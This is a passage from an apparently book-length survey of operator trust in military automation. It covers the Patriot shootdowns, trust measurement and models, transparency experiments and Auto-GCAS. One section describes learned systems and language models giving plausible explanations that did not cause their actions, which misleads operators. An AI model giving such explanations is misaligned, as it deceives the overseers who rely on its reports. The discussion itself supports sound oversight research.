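The operator who accepts 90% of both correct and incorrect recommendations matches their average reliance to the system's average reliability, but does worse than one who accepts everything, because most of the recommendations they reject are correct. The most successful operator accepts 895 recommendations, almost as many as the 900 accepted by the operator who chooses at random, but makes 95 more correct decisions. The entire gain comes from telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, which the overall acceptance rate does not measure.

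The advantage over blind acceptance is only 15 decisions, however. If this operator caught the same 60 errors but rejected more than 60 good recommendations, accepting everything would produce more correct decisions. The comparison can also change when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Blind acceptance then causes 1,000 units of harm, accepting 90% at random causes 990, and the discriminating operator causes 445. In a weapon system, spotting bad recommendations may therefore be worth far more than the count of correct decisions suggests.

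Operators can learn how much to trust a machine if it fails in ways they understand. Lee and See found that a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will keep using a faulty machine if they know about the fault in advance. When pilots knew that a display predicting the paths of other aircraft was not fully reliable, they divided their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data. Displays that explain a machine's reasoning might also help, although experiments on them have had mixed results.

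Operators also need time to monitor the system. In experiments where people only had to monitor an automated system, they caught almost all of its failures. When they also had other tasks and the system was highly reliable, they missed many more, even if they were experienced pilots. Doing the job by hand for ten minutes substantially improved their ability to detect later failures. The need for monitoring time conflicts with the military's main reason for wanting autonomous systems, which is to free operators for other tasks.

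### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode, in which it fires at a target unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, which the system had mistaken for a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Three airmen died. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft.

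The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre thought Patriot crews had an "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain it. John Hawley, a psychologist there, and his team traced the problem back many years. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected, but this information was never included in the crews' training. After the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, Patriot units came to value quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the machine. Crews trained by repeating routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did much as the Army had taught them.

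Misplaced trust was more dangerous in the war because coalition aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose that Patriot had recognised every missile and mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile. It would have classified more than 99.9% of the objects correctly but raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show how a crew could know a system's overall accuracy and still badly misjudge how often its alarms are right.

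The Tornado case fits the idea of overtrust fairly well, but the F/A-18 case is more complicated. Commanders had by then become more cautious about the system, and the fatal mistake was in predicting what it would do next. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the first accident, units kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile at the predicted location and found the F/A-18 instead.

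The Air Force then took away Patriot units' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Since a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission, this more or less took Patriot out of the war. The military had gone from accepting nearly all of the system's decisions to accepting almost none. Patriot's design encouraged such extremes, because its automatic mode gave operators few ways to intervene in individual decisions.

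Trust was not the only cause. The Defense Science Board says that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, that batteries had weak links to other air defences, and that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation alone was probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more blame on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot accident, specialists knew that the system lost precision when it ran for a long time and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

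This explanation is compatible with Hawley's. In both, the people who knew about a flaw had too little contact with the people who used the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS air defence system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their training, doctrine and procedures. An organisation therefore partly determines how much its operators trust a system. The Army has since added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened their training, and Hawley doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all.

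### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, and one common questionnaire has 14 items about how a person perceives a robot. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that people interpret the words differently and start with different ideas of what a robot is. Questionnaires also interrupt the work if researchers use them often. Researchers can instead watch behaviour, such as how often people accept advice or take over the controls. They can also continuously record signals from the body, including eye movements and pupil size.

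DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which included the AlphaDogfight Trials, combined several of these methods. In one, described in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), the pilot also serves as mission commander while a partly automated aircraft handles the dogfight, and an eye tracker in the helmet records where the pilot is looking. A pilot who trusts the automation should spend more time on the mission and less on checking the flying. Researchers used physiological data and the pilots' interactions with the system to model their trust, according to Halldale's trade press report *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The next step was to compare that trust with what the software could do. Without this comparison, researchers cannot tell from the measurements whether a pilot trusts the software too much or too little.

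A later experiment with funding from the same programme took place in real aircraft. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), pilots did combat-related tasks during live air combat manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to be flying. When given a system to help them divide their attention, the pilots performed their tasks better, reported less mental work and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance is encouraging, especially in real flight. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, since it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

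Measures of trust often disagree because each is also affected by other things. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot may trust it, or may just be too busy. Even questionnaires can give different results. In a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and See discuss, changes in the system's performance mostly affected people's ratings of its performance, while the presence of a fault had most effect on their ratings of its process. They also cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, against 19% for those who scored low, so a trusting attitude does not always make people careless.

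In an experiment, USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, gave 24 Army aviators a trust questionnaire and recorded how much they relied on the automation and how long they looked at it. Using several measures is sensible because a review by Cherrise Ficke and co-authors found that no single approach measures trust comprehensively across different kinds of team.

Javorsek's proposal for judging air combat software shows how easily trust and trustworthiness are confused. Car companies count the miles a self-driving car travels between "disengagements", when the human driver takes over, and Javorsek suggests that the Air Force count flying hours in the same way. A high figure may mean that the software is good, but it may also mean that the pilots have stopped noticing its mistakes.

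### Models of trust

A machine that could estimate its operator's trust might warn an operator who trusted it too much or reassure one who trusted it too little. Earlier models treated trust as changing gradually. After a fault, trust falls most sharply at first, and smaller effects follow. Lee and See report that one such model explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

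Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allow for people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. In its simplest form, their model is:

next trust = *a* × present trust + *b* × performance + *c*

Here *c* represents the effect of the surroundings. The model uses one set of values for *a*, *b* and *c* when the machine performs badly and another when it performs well, so a failure can affect trust more than a success of the same size. Other rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

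Williams and colleagues fitted the model to 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The supervisors decided how widely the robots should spread out. A wide formation covered the area faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors. The researchers then grouped people whose trust changed in similar ways, so that a system might estimate a new operator's trust without repeatedly asking about it. The simulation put nobody in danger, and the model predicts only how much people trust the machine, which may be more or less than they should.

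Webb and Hunt propose using estimates like these during a mission to keep trust "good enough" for the task. The system might try to raise trust when it is too low, or reduce it when the robot's abilities are a poor match for the job. A person could also take more control, so that the task requires less trust. This last option seems safest because it does not depend on changing what the operator believes.

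A simulation study shows what can go wrong if designers aim for high trust. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, modelled both the people and the robots in software. The scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score, 73.2, and the lowest rate of task success, 33.4%. The most productive team had the lowest trust score, 38.2. These results depend on the rules that Kalluri gave the simulated people, but they show that a plausible set of rules can make trust and success move in opposite directions.

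### Is trust the right thing to design for?

Some people object that designing for trust encourages persuasion, since it may be easier to make a system seem trustworthy than to make it trustworthy. There is good evidence that superficial features can increase trust. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Zacharias and colleagues recall ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching simple patterns in what people typed. Many users believed it understood them when it did not. A planning tool that justifies its advice in fluent English could easily have the same effect on a tired staff officer.

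The objection is strong against designers who assume that more trust is always better. It has less force against Lee and See, who aimed for appropriate trust from the start, or against the 2019 volume, which warns of both overtrust and undertrust. Designers still have to consider trust as well as reliability. An operator can see how well a machine carries out a task only by letting it do so, so people who distrust a good system at first may never find out that they were wrong.

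Trust is a poor measure of success. A better test would count how often operators accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and weight mistakes by the harm they would do. Testers would have to include some bad recommendations, because otherwise an operator who accepts everything without looking would get a perfect score.

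## Does transparency help operators rely on a system correctly?

Operators have to notice that a recommendation is bad before they can reject it. Designers can make this easier mainly by building a system that reasons about a problem much as a person would, or by showing the operator how the system reasons. Zacharias and colleagues call the first approach cognitive congruence and the second transparency, and combine them in the first of their four tenets of trust. Most experiments have tested transparency. They suggest that it usually helps people accept good advice, but the results are mixed on whether it helps people reject bad advice.

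### Thinking alike and showing the reasoning

Cognitive congruence is how closely a system's way of representing and solving a problem matches a person's. Zacharias and colleagues explain it using frames, which are remembered outlines of familiar kinds of situations. For example, someone on a morning commute takes a traffic jam to mean being late for work, while someone on an evening out takes it to mean being late for the film. If a soldier and a robot share a frame, they can draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, or from different but compatible evidence, as when the soldier sees smoke and the robot detects heat. They may still disagree, but they will have the same situation in mind.

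Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba, expects trouble between self-driving cars and pedestrians because they lack a shared frame of reference. People use unwritten rules to decide who goes first, and a car that lacks those rules will interpret the same street differently.

Zacharias and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what a frame is, let alone how to give a person and a machine the same one. Congruence would also require a machine to give up any method that works because it is unlike a person's. A machine that only seems to reason like a person encourages people to credit it with abilities it lacks, as ELIZA's users did. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, has proposed that designers make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and that each system identify itself at the start of every interaction.

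Transparency is a weaker requirement than congruence. It is how far a person can see and follow what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A route planner might compare a million routes, which no person would do, and still show that it chose one to avoid a radar. The operator can then check whether the radar is there without understanding the search. Zacharias and colleagues therefore want transparency whether or not congruence is achievable, though they also think people can learn to work with an opaque system by training with it, as handlers do with animals.

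They expect transparency to increase trust and so help new systems gain acceptance. They cite research, including studies of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, in which people trusted a system more when they understood it better.

### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) expect transparency to lower trust, rather than raise it, when a display reveals that a system is unreliable. Their model, developed at the Army Research Laboratory, has guided much of the later research.

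The model borrows its structure from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. Endsley's three levels describe the operator's grasp of the whole situation. The levels in the transparency model describe what a display should show about the machine:

- Level 1 is its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
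- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

In the invented example below, software recommends how to photograph a bridge. Most of the graphic devices come from designs that Chen and colleagues describe.

| Level | What the map shows | What the text says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dashed line from Drone 2 to the bridge, passing north of a ridge | Goal: photograph the bridge by 14:30. Proposal: send Drone 2 by the northern route. Fuel: 60%. |
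| 2 | A shaded circle around a radar south of the ridge. Drone 1 has a large icon because it could arrive first, but a faint one because it is poorly equipped for the job | The southern route is shorter but passes within range of a reported radar. Drone 1 has no infrared camera, and there is fog at the bridge. |
| 3 | A band around the dashed line, which widens where the drone's path is less certain | Expected arrival: 14:20, probably between 14:10 and 14:35. Expected fuel on return: 20%, against a minimum of 15%. The wind report is four hours old, and a stronger headwind could take fuel below the minimum. |

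Each level helps the operator catch a different kind of mistake. Level 1 is enough to reveal that the software has the wrong bridge or the wrong deadline. If the operator has just heard that an air strike destroyed the radar, the northern route only looks rather long at level 1, but level 2 makes it clear that the plan depends on old information. Level 3 would help an operator who knows that the wind has picked up since the last report.

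Operators don't always need all three levels. In Endsley's theory, people have to perceive things before they can understand them, but Chen and colleagues think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

Level 3 is the hardest to display well because people misread probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it looks like a fivefold improvement when expressed as odds (19:1 to 99:1). Chen and colleagues suggest replacing bare numbers with ranges and pictures, and training operators to read them. They also suggest presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take bigger gambles when the same choice is described in terms of losses. This may avoid one bias, but it also lets the designer steer operators towards a plan, which seems out of place in a display meant to inform them.

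Chen and colleagues judge a display by how well operators tell good advice from bad. They add that a simple count of acceptances and rejections misses some errors, because an operator may rightly reject a plan and then replace it with another bad one, for example by sending the drone past a second radar.

### The Army's experiments

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on people directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software offered a first choice and a backup plan. Participants did eight missions at each of three transparency levels, and in three of every eight the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. The lowest level showed only the plans. The middle level added the software's reasons, such as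 a vehicle's speed or equipment. The highest also showed uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed to an unknown degree.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on convoy routing, each with 60 people whose average age was about 21. Participants supervised a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from headquarters. Over three missions, a program called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of which were bad. In the first experiment, one group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or four hours.

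The figures for the first experiment below are converted from average numbers of mistakes. The vehicle planning figures come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation.

| Experiment | What people saw | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans only | 76% | 55% |
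| | Plus reasons | 87% | 67% |
| | Plus uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation only | 93% | 46% |
| | Plus reason | 91% | 81% |
| | Plus age of report | 94% | 56% |

In both experiments, giving people reasons helped them reject bad advice, but adding more information had opposite effects. The note about uncertainty gave people grounds to question a plan, and they rejected more of the bad ones. Showing the age of the report undid most of the benefit of the reason. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous because people were not told whether a four-hour-old report of fog was too old to act on. The type of information therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

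Neither experiment found that transparency increased workload or slowed decisions. In the vehicle-planning experiment, people trusted the recommendations more and made better decisions at the highest transparency setting than at the lowest. In the convoy experiment, however, the group that caught the most bad advice reported the least trust, scoring 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The third group reported the most trust, scoring 62, but accepted more than twice as many bad recommendations. Trust ratings would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing among the convoy displays.

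In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, however, RoboLeader's explanations made no significant difference. They were longer than in the first experiment and included how it had weighed each hazard. This time the map also showed everyone the hazards on the alternative route as well as the current one. People who saw no explanation accepted an average of only 1.0 of the six bad recommendations, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment, presumably because the map already showed them most of what they needed to know.

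However, they had also become more suspicious of good advice. Judging by their overall scores, they rejected between three and four of the 12 good recommendations, compared with about one in the first experiment. They made fewer correct decisions in total, even though they caught more of the software's mistakes.

Bhaskara reviewed these experiments along with three others and found no clear answer about how much information to show. In one study, people understood a robot better when they saw predictions of what it would do next, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In another, people directing a team of soldiers used more fuel when they could see the predicted consequences of each route than when they saw only the software's reasoning. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which trust rose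 with transparency and then levelled off once the display included uncertainty.

These studies are hard to combine because each used its own definition of high transparency. They are also not very independent, since Chen was an author of at least four of the five that Bhaskara reviewed. None of the five measured whether transparency gave operators a more accurate understanding of how the software worked, which is supposed to be why it helps.

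### A less encouraging replication

A group at the University of Western Australia, working with Australian defence researchers, has since run a longer series of experiments. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest two, one with 73 students and the other with 88. For each of 150 missions, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. The software's first choice was right 80% of the time.

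At the low setting, the display showed how much weight the software gave each of the three factors. The high setting also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations. If the software had overlooked rain on a route, the chart had no rain symbol, so a careful person could find the mistake.

In the first experiment, the high transparency setting raised acceptance of good advice from 88% to 92%. People rejected bad advice slightly less often, but the difference was not significant. The second experiment had similar results, except that people also decided faster with greater transparency.

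These effects were weaker than Tatasciore and colleagues had found before, so they pooled six of their experiments. On average, the fuller display led people to accept more good advice, decide faster, report less workload and trust the software more, but it did not help them reject bad advice.

The pooled analysis also found that people became better at telling good advice from bad, which seems to contradict this. The explanation lies in how psychologists measure discrimination:

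sensitivity = *z*(share of good advice accepted) − *z*(share of bad advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose people accept 88% of the good advice and 40% of the bad. The *z* values are 1.18 and −0.25, and sensitivity is the difference between them, 1.43. If people accept 92% of the good advice and the same share of the bad, sensitivity rises to 1.66. They have become better at telling good advice from bad without rejecting any more of the bad advice.

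When a study of transparency reports "more accurate" use of automation, it may therefore mean only that people reject good advice less often. This is useful because most advice is good, but the Patriot crews of 2003 needed help with bad advice, which is rarer.

One objection to transparency is that explanations persuade people to accept wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues found that the fuller display increased people's bias towards agreeing with the software. But the standard measure of bias uses the same two values of *z*, so it also shifts if people merely accept more good advice. The pooled results show that transparency did not protect people from bad advice, but not that it misled them. In some earlier experiments that the paper cites, people with more transparent systems rejected less bad advice, which gives the objection some support.

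Operators got better at rejecting bad advice in the Army's experiments but not in the Australian ones. One likely reason is that the mistakes had different sources. In the Army's experiments, operators often had the fact that RoboLeader was missing. For example, headquarters might have reported that an area was clear while RoboLeader was still avoiding fog there. Once operators saw that RoboLeader was avoiding fog, they knew which message mattered. In the Australian task, the mistake was inside the calculation. To find it, operators had to compare the charts with the map in less than half a minute, which is not much easier than choosing the vehicle themselves.

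The software in the Australian experiments was also wrong less often, in one in five cases rather than one in three or more. People who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them. An experiment that varied the source and frequency of mistakes separately could test both explanations.

### How much information is too much?

Workload stayed level in the Army's experiments and fell in the Australian ones. This is reassuring, because adding information to a display gives operators more to read, and clutter can hide what matters. However, the Australian participants had only one task, and Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that real operators have several. The Army's convoy supervisors did have other tasks, and they found as many threats with the explanations as without them.

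Better graphics can reduce how much operators have to read, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about a system's trustworthiness. They doubt that people could remember so many combinations, some of which look almost the same.

In their latest experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues mainly tested whether letting operators ask for more detail when they want it improves their decisions. It did not. Participants chose the fuller display for about 41% of missions, although it took no extra time. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they thought difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus payment, and about a fifth of all participants never chose it.

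People ask for an explanation when they feel unsure, so an operator who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. If a mistake would have very serious consequences, it seems safer for the display to show the main reason by default.

### Does performance matter more than explanation?

Some AI researchers doubt that operators need to understand a system that works. Peter Norvig has pointed to the success of statistical language models, which learn from large amounts of text and are hard to interpret. Yann LeCun asked, "How important is the interpretability of your taxi driver?" Zacharias and colleagues reply that it becomes important when the driver takes you to the wrong airport. They add that in many applications people mainly need to understand a decision and be able to correct it, even if the system does not always find the best solution.

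The objection holds when the opaque system is sufficiently more accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, an operator who was good at spotting errors made 915 correct decisions with software that was right 90% of the time. An opaque system that was right 92% of the time would produce 920 correct decisions even if the operator accepted every recommendation. Designers who give up accuracy for explanations should be able to show that the benefit outweighs the lost accuracy.

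But this comparison works only if the 92% holds in use. A passenger can ignore how a taxi driver thinks because the driver has a licence and years of experience on much the same roads. A military system that performed well in tests may then meet an enemy who behaves differently, and in that case knowing how the system works is more useful than knowing its record. An explanation can also help engineers find and fix a fault after the mission, even if the operator never had time to read it.

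Designers can sometimes keep a complicated calculation and still explain its result on a display, as with the route planner that avoids a radar, but this only works if the explanation is true.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The explanations in the main experiments accurately described what the software had done, or what participants were supposed to think it had done. The experimenters wrote RoboLeader's messages. Bhaskara notes that in the vehicle-planning experiment the supporting information was always correct, even when the recommendation was wrong. The Australian bar charts accurately displayed the software's errors. These experiments therefore show what people can do with accurate explanations, but they provide little evidence about learned systems whose explanations may be wrong.

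In software with hand-written rules, the rule that applied is the reason for the action, and a display can report it. A neural network has no such rule. It turns measurements into actions through a very large number of multiplications, none of which is labelled with a reason such as "avoid the radar". Engineers can add a second program that supplies reasons, or ask a language model to explain its own answer, but either method may produce a reason that fits the action but did not cause it.

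Suppose the software in the bridge example is a network that has learned to choose northern routes because they happened to be safer on the maps used to train it. A separate program generates an explanation for the choice, which is that the northern route avoids the radar. The operator checks, confirms that there is a radar to the south, and accepts the plan. On the next mission the radar is in the north, and the network still chooses the northern route. The false explanation does more harm than no explanation would, because it passes a sensible check and gives the operator a reason to rely on the network again.

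Engineers can test an explanation by changing the reason it gives. For example, they can remove the radar from a simulated map and run the network again. If the route still goes north, the radar was probably not the reason. The test is not conclusive, because there may have been two reasons, each sufficient by itself. Engineers should therefore also change things the explanation does not mention and see whether the route changes. Even then, they learn only about the situations they tried.

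Systems that combine several methods can give partial but true explanations of their behaviour. The Brazilian behaviour tree described earlier could report that its hand-written collision avoidance had taken over from the learned network, and Lockheed's dogfighting program could report which of its three styles it had selected. In both systems, any explanation of why a network had chosen a particular manoeuvre would be less certain. Zacharias and colleagues mention DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which aimed to develop more explainable models and better ways of presenting explanations.

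Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so it may be better to show operators evidence they can check. If a pilot using Dantas's question-answering system can read the manual passage beside the answer, they can judge whether the passage supports the answer without knowing how the model produced it.

### When transparency helps

Transparency seems to help most when it gives the operator a specific fact to compare with something they already know. Facts about a system's limits are especially useful. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a scheduling aid used green, yellow and red to show the reliability of each piece of information behind its advice. When the work became demanding, performance dropped less for people with this display than for people without it.

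Operators can also learn such facts before a mission, when they have more time. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes a study in which people learned during training how a robot's surroundings affected its abilities, including which materials interfered with it. Afterwards, they tended to rely on the robot more appropriately and were more likely to agree with it where those materials were absent.

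An explanation helps little if it repeats what is already on the map or if operators can't tell what it implies. Some people also benefit more than others from the same explanation. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, participants who were good at mentally rotating shapes chose better routes than other participants when they saw RoboLeader's reasons, but not when they saw only its recommendations. Most of the evidence comes from students in simulators, so trained crews may do better, or may have learned to stop reading explanations that are nearly always right.

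Finally, operators need time to use the information a system shows them. If the US Air Force's fast planning tools had given a reason for every plan, the person checking the plans would only have had more to read in the same time.

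## What do shared awareness, interfaces and training add?

Showing operators a machine's reasons helps only if they have time to look, can find the reasons on the display, and know the machine well enough to interpret them. Zacharias and colleagues' other three tenets of trust address these conditions by calling for people and machines to share an awareness of the situation, communicate through interfaces that suit people, and train together. Some evidence supports each tenet, but one of the most successful systems in service, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), has almost no information about its pilot.

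### What each needs to know about the other

Endsley's three stages of situation awareness are perception, understanding and projection. A pilot might perceive a warning light, understand that an enemy radar has found the aircraft, and project that the aircraft will be within missile range in two minutes. Zacharias and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system also needs all three stages to do its job and to earn people's trust. The human and the system must also apply these stages to each other.

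The table below adapts their list to an invented case, in which a fighter pilot has sent a drone ahead to watch a road.

| Stage | What the pilot needs to know about the drone | What the drone needs to know about the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Its fuel, its current task and whether its camera works | How busy the pilot is, and with what |
| Understanding | Whether it can still see the road through the fog | Whether the pilot's change of course will break the radio link |
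| Projection | When it will have to leave | When the pilot will need the pictures |

Ideally, the pilot's picture of the drone would match the drone's record of itself, and the drone's picture of the pilot would match the pilot's own. Zacharias and colleagues think this is very unlikely except in trivial cases. They see the key design issue as how much overlap a team needs, but they don't say how much is enough. At a minimum, they say, a system must monitor its own health and its surroundings, or people won't trust or use it.

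They also suggest that self-awareness might require some form of artificial consciousness, and discuss a theory of what a conscious system would need. According to that theory, ordinary digital computers experience nothing, so it offers little help to anyone programming one. A drone can record that its camera has failed without being conscious, and nothing in the table seems to require more than that.

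### Models of models

To anticipate what the pilot will do, the drone needs a model of the pilot. But the pilot also has a model of the drone, which a complete model of the pilot would have to include, and so on without end. The number of models also grows quickly with the size of the team. If everyone models everyone else, a team of *n* members needs *n*(*n* − 1) models at the first level, and each further level needs *n* − 1 times as many as the one before. One pilot with three drones would need 12 models at the first level, 36 at the second and 108 at the third.

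Zacharias and colleagues expect practical systems to stop at the first level. This is sensible, but a first-level model can miss the pilot's mistaken beliefs about the drone. Suppose the drone has fired its last missile and the pilot believes it has one left. With a first-level model, the drone can predict that the pilot is about to attack. To detect that the pilot is counting on a missile that isn't there, it would need a second-level model, which includes what the pilot believes about the drone. The drone could instead report every important change in its condition, but the pilot would already know about many of them.

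Experiments by Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke suggest that such unprompted reports matter. Teams of three flew a simulated drone to photograph targets, and in some teams the pilot was a program, or "synthetic teammate". Team members could "push" information by anticipating what a teammate needed, or "pull" it by asking. Zacharias and colleagues report that pushing was more important than pulling, and that teams with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human teams.

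A likely reason is that a pilot who believes the missing missile is there, like the confidently wrong operator described earlier, doesn't know to ask. The causes may be more complicated, though, since a team that is already doing well has more time to help its members. The synthetic pilot also predates modern language models. A current model would write much better messages, but it would still need to work out what its teammates didn't know.

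Zacharias and colleagues cite research in which people performed better when a system avoided interrupting them at busy moments or signalled that it was about to interrupt. This helped regardless of how reliable the system was.

### Out of the loop

A person who only monitors a machine tends to be slow to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what it is. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". Endsley gave three causes in the 2015 volume:

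- The interface often gives too little feedback about what the machine is doing.
- People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention can decline after as little as 30 minutes.
- Someone who is watching takes in information more passively than someone who is doing the task.

A better display mainly addresses the first cause. The other two come from monitoring itself, so designers also have to consider which tasks to give the machine. People keep situation awareness fairly well when a machine gathers information or carries out their decisions. They lose more of it when the machine generates the options or chooses between them, presumably because choosing forces people to think about the situation.

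Automation can also add work when people are already busy. In airliners, it has often reduced pilots' workload during the quiet cruise but increased it during take-off and landing.

Endsley preferred software that critiques a person's plan to software that proposes one. A person who sees the machine's answer first tends to favour it, even when it is wrong. Software that critiques avoids this because the person has already made a decision, and it can quickly simulate the plan to look for flaws. But this gives up much of the benefit of a fast planner. People were far slower than the software in the Air Force's DASH experiments, and commanders who need a plan at once cannot wait for a person to write the first draft.

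Current flight tests put people in the monitoring role. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports tests of AI-capable F-16s in which a human is "on the loop", which means supervising the software and stepping in if necessary. Test pilots expect and prepare for failures, so they are among the people least likely to lose track of what the software is doing. A harder test of human monitoring would use a squadron pilot at the end of a long, uneventful patrol.

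### Calling plays

The Air Force Research Laboratory built a planner called IMPACT to let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles without steering each of them. It borrows the idea of a playbook from team sports, in which a coach calls a play by name and the players already know their parts. In its main scenario, an operator defends a military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. To put a building under surveillance from the air:

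1. The operator chooses the type of play and the location, for example by clicking on a map, using a menu or speaking.
2. The planner recommends a vehicle, based on its sensors, travel time, fuel and the weather.
3. Another program finds the shortest route that avoids no-fly zones.
4. The operator can add facts the software lacks, such as the size of the target or the visibility, and the planner adjusts its recommendation.
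5. While the play runs, the planner monitors it and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

The operator can also specify every detail of a play or steer a vehicle by hand, and can choose differently for each task. The vehicle-planning experiments on transparency described earlier simulated this kind of work.

A named play reduces the need for models of models, because operator and machine both know in advance what it involves. But someone has to write each play beforehand. When no play covers a situation, the operator has to specify the details or take manual control, so unfamiliar events create the most work. Zacharias and colleagues also warn that people tend to consider only the options that a machine lists.

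In one evaluation, a mouse and keyboard were more efficient than speech and touch for a seated person who made frequent inputs, even though speech and touch are natural ways for people to communicate. The result may not apply in a cockpit, because a fighter pilot's hands are busy.

### A system that takes the controls

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up or blacked out in a hard turn. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Older systems only sounded a warning, which could not help an unconscious pilot and to which a disoriented one might respond with the wrong manoeuvre. False alarms also made pilots distrust the warnings.

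Auto-GCAS flies the recovery itself:

1. The software continuously compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain, and calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now.
2. As the danger grows, two arrow-shaped marks called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display. They meet when the system is about to act.
3. If the pilot has not recovered by almost the last possible moment, the system takes control, levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
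4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot with the wings level.

Endsley used Auto GCAS as an example of full autonomy, in which people cannot intervene. This is not quite right, because pilots can switch the system off. Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) also mentions an override.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three principles behind the design in order of priority. The system must do no harm, must not get in the pilot's way, and must avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them in combat, and it could not save anyone once it was off.

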